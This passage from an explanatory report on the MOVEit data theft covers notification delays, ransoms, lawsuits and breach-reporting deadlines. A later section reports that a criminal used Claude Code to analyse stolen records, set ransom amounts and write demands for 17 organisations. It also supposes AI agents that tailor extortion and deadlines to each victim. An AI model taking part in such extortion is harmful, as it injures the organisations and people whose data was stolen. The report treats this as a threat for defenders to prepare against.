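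Most of the delay came from the first investigation, which missed the theft. WPS had patched within days, so its response looked successful for a year. A contractor that finds no sign of theft when hundreds of other users of the same software have lost data should get a second investigation, ideally while the logs still exist.

The later steps were slow too. WPS needed weeks to read the copied files, and the first batch contained no personal data. CMS then took 60 days to announce the letters, the longest that American health privacy rules allow after an organisation discovers a breach.

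CMS also reported 3,112,815 affected people to the health department, more than three times the number of letters. The HIPAA Journal's *CMS Confirms 3.1 Million Individuals Affected by MOVEit Hack* (2024) explains that the larger figure included people who had died and people who were not Medicare patients. Emsisoft's count ended ten days before WPS told CMS, so it can't include this breach. CMS had already reported another 2,342,357 people whose data Cl0p took from a different contractor, Maximus.

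CMS's *Notice of Privacy Incident Potentially Impacting Some People with Medicare* (2024) gave a telephone number for patients whose letters came back undelivered.

A vague warning from a contractor can also delay notification. Pension Benefit Information (PBI) checks whether members of American pension funds have died. It told CalPERS, California's public pension fund, about the theft on 6 June 2023. CalPERS took more than two weeks to tell its members because PBI did not explain in its first message whose data the thieves had taken, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS, CalSTRS, Genworth Among Those Affected by MOVEit Data Breach*. Another PBI client, TIAA, manages pensions for 15,000 institutions, many of which then had to warn their own employees.

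Notification can be faster when the victim runs the software itself. Union Bank and Trust, a Nebraska bank, heard from Progress around 31 May and began writing to 204,291 people around 30 June, according to a court filing, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026).

### Ransoms and lawsuits

Few victims seem to have paid Cl0p, but those who did paid a lot. Coveware, which helps companies handle extortion, estimated in *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) that the gang might earn $75 million to $100 million from a handful of victims. It believed that only a tiny share of victims had tried to negotiate. Charles Carmakal of the response firm Mandiant told Computer Weekly that many victims had paid, whereas Sophos had seen no payments among the victims it worked with. The total is uncertain because each firm knows mainly about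 its own clients.

Paying to keep stolen data private is a poor bargain because nobody can check that the thief has deleted every copy, whereas a ransomware victim can test whether the decryption key works. Cl0p said it had deleted the data it took from governments, cities and police, but Emsisoft found that in July 2023 the group listed the British and Irish communications regulators as victims.

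The MOVEit lawsuits have continued for three years. A federal judge in Boston is handling claims against Progress and more than 100 businesses, health providers and public bodies, according to Law360's *IN RE*, a running record of the case. In August 2025 the judge let negligence claims proceed against Progress and four groups of companies chosen as test cases. Six settlements between August 2024 and April 2026 total about $31 million, the largest being $9.95 million from the National Student Clearinghouse.

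Individuals will not get much of this money. Union Bank agreed to pay about $2.4 million, and its customers can claim either their losses, up to a limit, or $100 in cash. Even before lawyers' fees, the fund could pay $100 to only about 24,000 of the 204,291 people affected. The bank denied any fault, and the settlement did not resolve its argument that using a trusted product, as thousands of other organisations did, could not be negligent.

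### The gang's shortage of people

Cl0p could steal files automatically, but people had to read them and negotiate. According to the FBI and CISA, the gang claimed to have hit about 130 victims in ten days in an earlier campaign against a product called GoAnywhere, and then spent several weeks going through the data and sending ransom notes to senior executives. The gang had many more victims to deal with after MOVEit.

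Carmakal told Computer Weekly that Cl0p was "a small team" that was overwhelmed by the volume of data and making mistakes. Christopher Budd of Sophos thought the gang had asked victims to contact it because it had too many to handle. According to Insurance Journal, a lawyer advising victims said downloads from Cl0p's website were so slow that hardly anyone could get the stolen data. The gang later set up faster ways to share it.

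Kroll found that Cl0p probably had its MOVEit attack ready before the GoAnywhere thefts but ran the two campaigns one after the other. A shortage of people would explain this. Cl0p may also have wanted to keep the MOVEit flaw secret until it had finished exploiting the one in GoAnywhere.

Other criminals avoid the problem by not negotiating. Coveware describes gangs that automatically lock large numbers of storage devices and charge every victim the same low price to avoid paying negotiators. The price has to be low because the gangs don't adjust it to what each victim can afford.

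Suppose a gang needs 40 hours of human work per victim to read the stolen files and negotiate. Ten people who each work 40 hours a week could handle ten victims a week, so they would need almost two years for 1,000. If AI cut the human work to two hours per victim, they would need five weeks.

Because of the shortage, many MOVEit victims had weeks to investigate before anyone published their data, and some may never have received a personal demand.

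### Whether AI agents remove the limit

AI can already do much of the work of reading stolen data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude went through the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This is good evidence that one person can now tailor demands to many victims, though 17 is far fewer than Cl0p had in the MOVEit attacks.

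There is less evidence on negotiation. Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) reported that researchers had seen criminals use chatbots to negotiate, but that most criminal uses of AI were still outliers. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* reported that a ransomware group called Global promoted chatbots as a way to increase pressure on victims. Global has since shut down. Neither account shows that a chatbot got better results than a person.

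More recent cases mainly concern the break-in. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) describes Jadepuffer, an AI-driven threat that can steal data and lock systems without a person directing each step. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack that a person and an AI agent carried out together. If AI speeds up break-ins more than negotiations, more victims will be waiting for the gang's attention. This may have happened in the Seoul police case, where the suspects are accused of stealing from more than 90 organisations but demanded money from only 38.

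In *Beyond the Hype*, the British defence think tank RUSI doubts that criminals will adopt AI agents widely while their existing methods pay well. It attributes the growth of ransomware partly to people who chose what to steal and tailored the first demand to each victim. But those methods may be paying less well. Google Cloud reports that ransom amounts and the share of victims who pay have been falling, even though gangs named a record number of victims in 2025. A gang that earns less from each victim has a good reason to automate the work, and the 2025 case suggests that AI can now do this tailoring.

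#### The gang that was too busy to collect

In December 2026, TechRadar claimed in the headline of *'We are too busy currently'* that hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they were too busy to collect ransoms. TechRadar took the claim from a Reuters survey carried by Claims Journal, where the only evidence for it is Guy Segal's anecdote about an American company whose attackers told it to wait and added, "We will return when we have capacity."

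The story rests on a second-hand account of one message. Segal's firm, Sygnia, had turned the company away, so Segal may not have seen the negotiation. The report does not establish that this gang used AI, and the gang may have had other reasons to stall. The story fits what Carmakal and Budd observed about Cl0p in 2023, but one case can't show how common the problem is.

Even if the account is accurate, the limit it describes may not last. Collecting payment from a victim who has agreed to pay is one of the easiest parts of extortion to automate. A gang might still want a person to handle this step, because an agent that sends a decryption key too early or gives out the wrong payment address could lose the whole ransom.

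When a gang is busy, a company whose data it has stolen has more time to prepare before publication, but a company with locked files and no backups stays shut while it waits for the gang to respond.

### If every victim gets full attention

Responders should plan for a gang that can tailor its extortion to each of hundreds of victims at once, although nobody has yet documented one. Such a gang could read each victim's accounts and insurance policy, then demand slightly less than the victim can pay. It could also find the most embarrassing file and attach it to the first message.

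Cl0p gave all its MOVEit victims about a week, but an AI agent could give each victim a day and time the deadline for just before a company publishes its results or a hospital opens a new service. Victims would then have to decide whether to pay before they knew what they had lost, since even a fairly quick organisation such as Union Bank took a month to start writing to the people affected.

Organisations can best prepare by storing less data and recording whose data they hold. They can delete files from a transfer server as soon as the recipient has collected them, and keep a separate list of the people whose data each file contained. After a theft, they can use the list to find who was affected instead of reading every document. AI tools can help read any files not on the list, and the victim has an advantage over the thieves here because it knows what its own files are for. Someone should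 still check a sample of the results, since missing one file could leave thousands of people without notification.

Responders will also have to identify false extortion demands. Coveware uses the term "phantom incidents" for cases in which criminals who have stolen nothing demand small sums from many companies. AI could make these demands far more convincing by adding details from old leaks. A company that receives a demand should therefore ask for proof and check it against its own logs before negotiating or announcing anything.

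Agents could also use the law to threaten victims. In November 2023 a gang complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed a breach. Another group, Qilin, offers its members in-house legal services, according to ISACA. An agent could draft a complaint to the right regulator for every victim in every country. Victims that report promptly have much less to fear from such complaints.

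### Who must be told, and by when

The main rules differ both in their deadlines and in who receives the report.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Patients, the health department and, for large breaches, the media | 60 days after discovery at most |
| US state laws | Residents, and often the state's attorney general | 30 days for residents in California and New York; longer, or no fixed number, in many other states |
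| US securities rule of 2023 | Investors, through a public filing | Four working days after a listed company decides that the incident is material |
| US banking rule | The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank decides that the incident has seriously disrupted its business or probably will |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
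| GDPR, if people face a high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | The national response team or regulator | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, a month for the final one |
| EU financial sector law (DORA) | The financial regulator | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |

European law requires organisations to notify the authorities within days but sets no fixed deadline for telling the public. American law sets more definite deadlines for notifying individuals, but they are long. The American banking rule was written for disruption, so a bank that has a million records stolen while its systems keep running may not have to report the theft under it.

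Nearly all these deadlines run from when an organisation discovers the breach or reaches a decision about it, so they could not have prevented WPS's year-long delay. They can also run one after another. Under the health privacy rules, a contractor has up to 60 days to tell its client, and the client then usually has another 60 days to tell patients. A subcontractor adds 60 more, so a patient could lawfully be told as late as six months after the first discovery. Contracts can set much shorter limits, and an organisation should check them before it hands over any data.

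No single report satisfies all the authorities on either side of the Atlantic, but several rules let one report serve more than one authority. Under GDPR, a company with its main European office in Ireland can report a breach that affects several countries to the Irish authority alone, but a company with no office in the EU must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. A bank sends its DORA report to its financial regulator, which passes it on to other authorities, but the bank must also report under GDPR if the thieves took personal data.

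The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026, gives software makers one platform for reporting flaws that attackers are using to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar single entry point for reports under GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and remove the requirement to report those that pose no high risk.

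The United States has no equivalent. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies, and state laws add more. The planned federal rule for critical infrastructure, still under review, would let organizations meet its requirement by submitting a similar report to another agency, if the two agencies had agreed to share it.

In a mass event, filing separate reports with each authority adds up to a lot of work. If 1,000 victims each owe reports to six authorities and each report takes five hours, the total is 30,000 hours. Much of that work would fall in the first three days, on the same lawyers and investigators who are trying to find out what happened. AI tools could fill in most of the forms from one set of facts, but they would also copy any early mistake into all six reports.

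Contractors can reduce some of the duplication by notifying people on their clients' behalf. WPS sent the letters to Medicare patients, and CMS filed the report with the health department for both organizations. A contractor with 1,000 clients could do the same if its contracts specified in advance who notifies whom.
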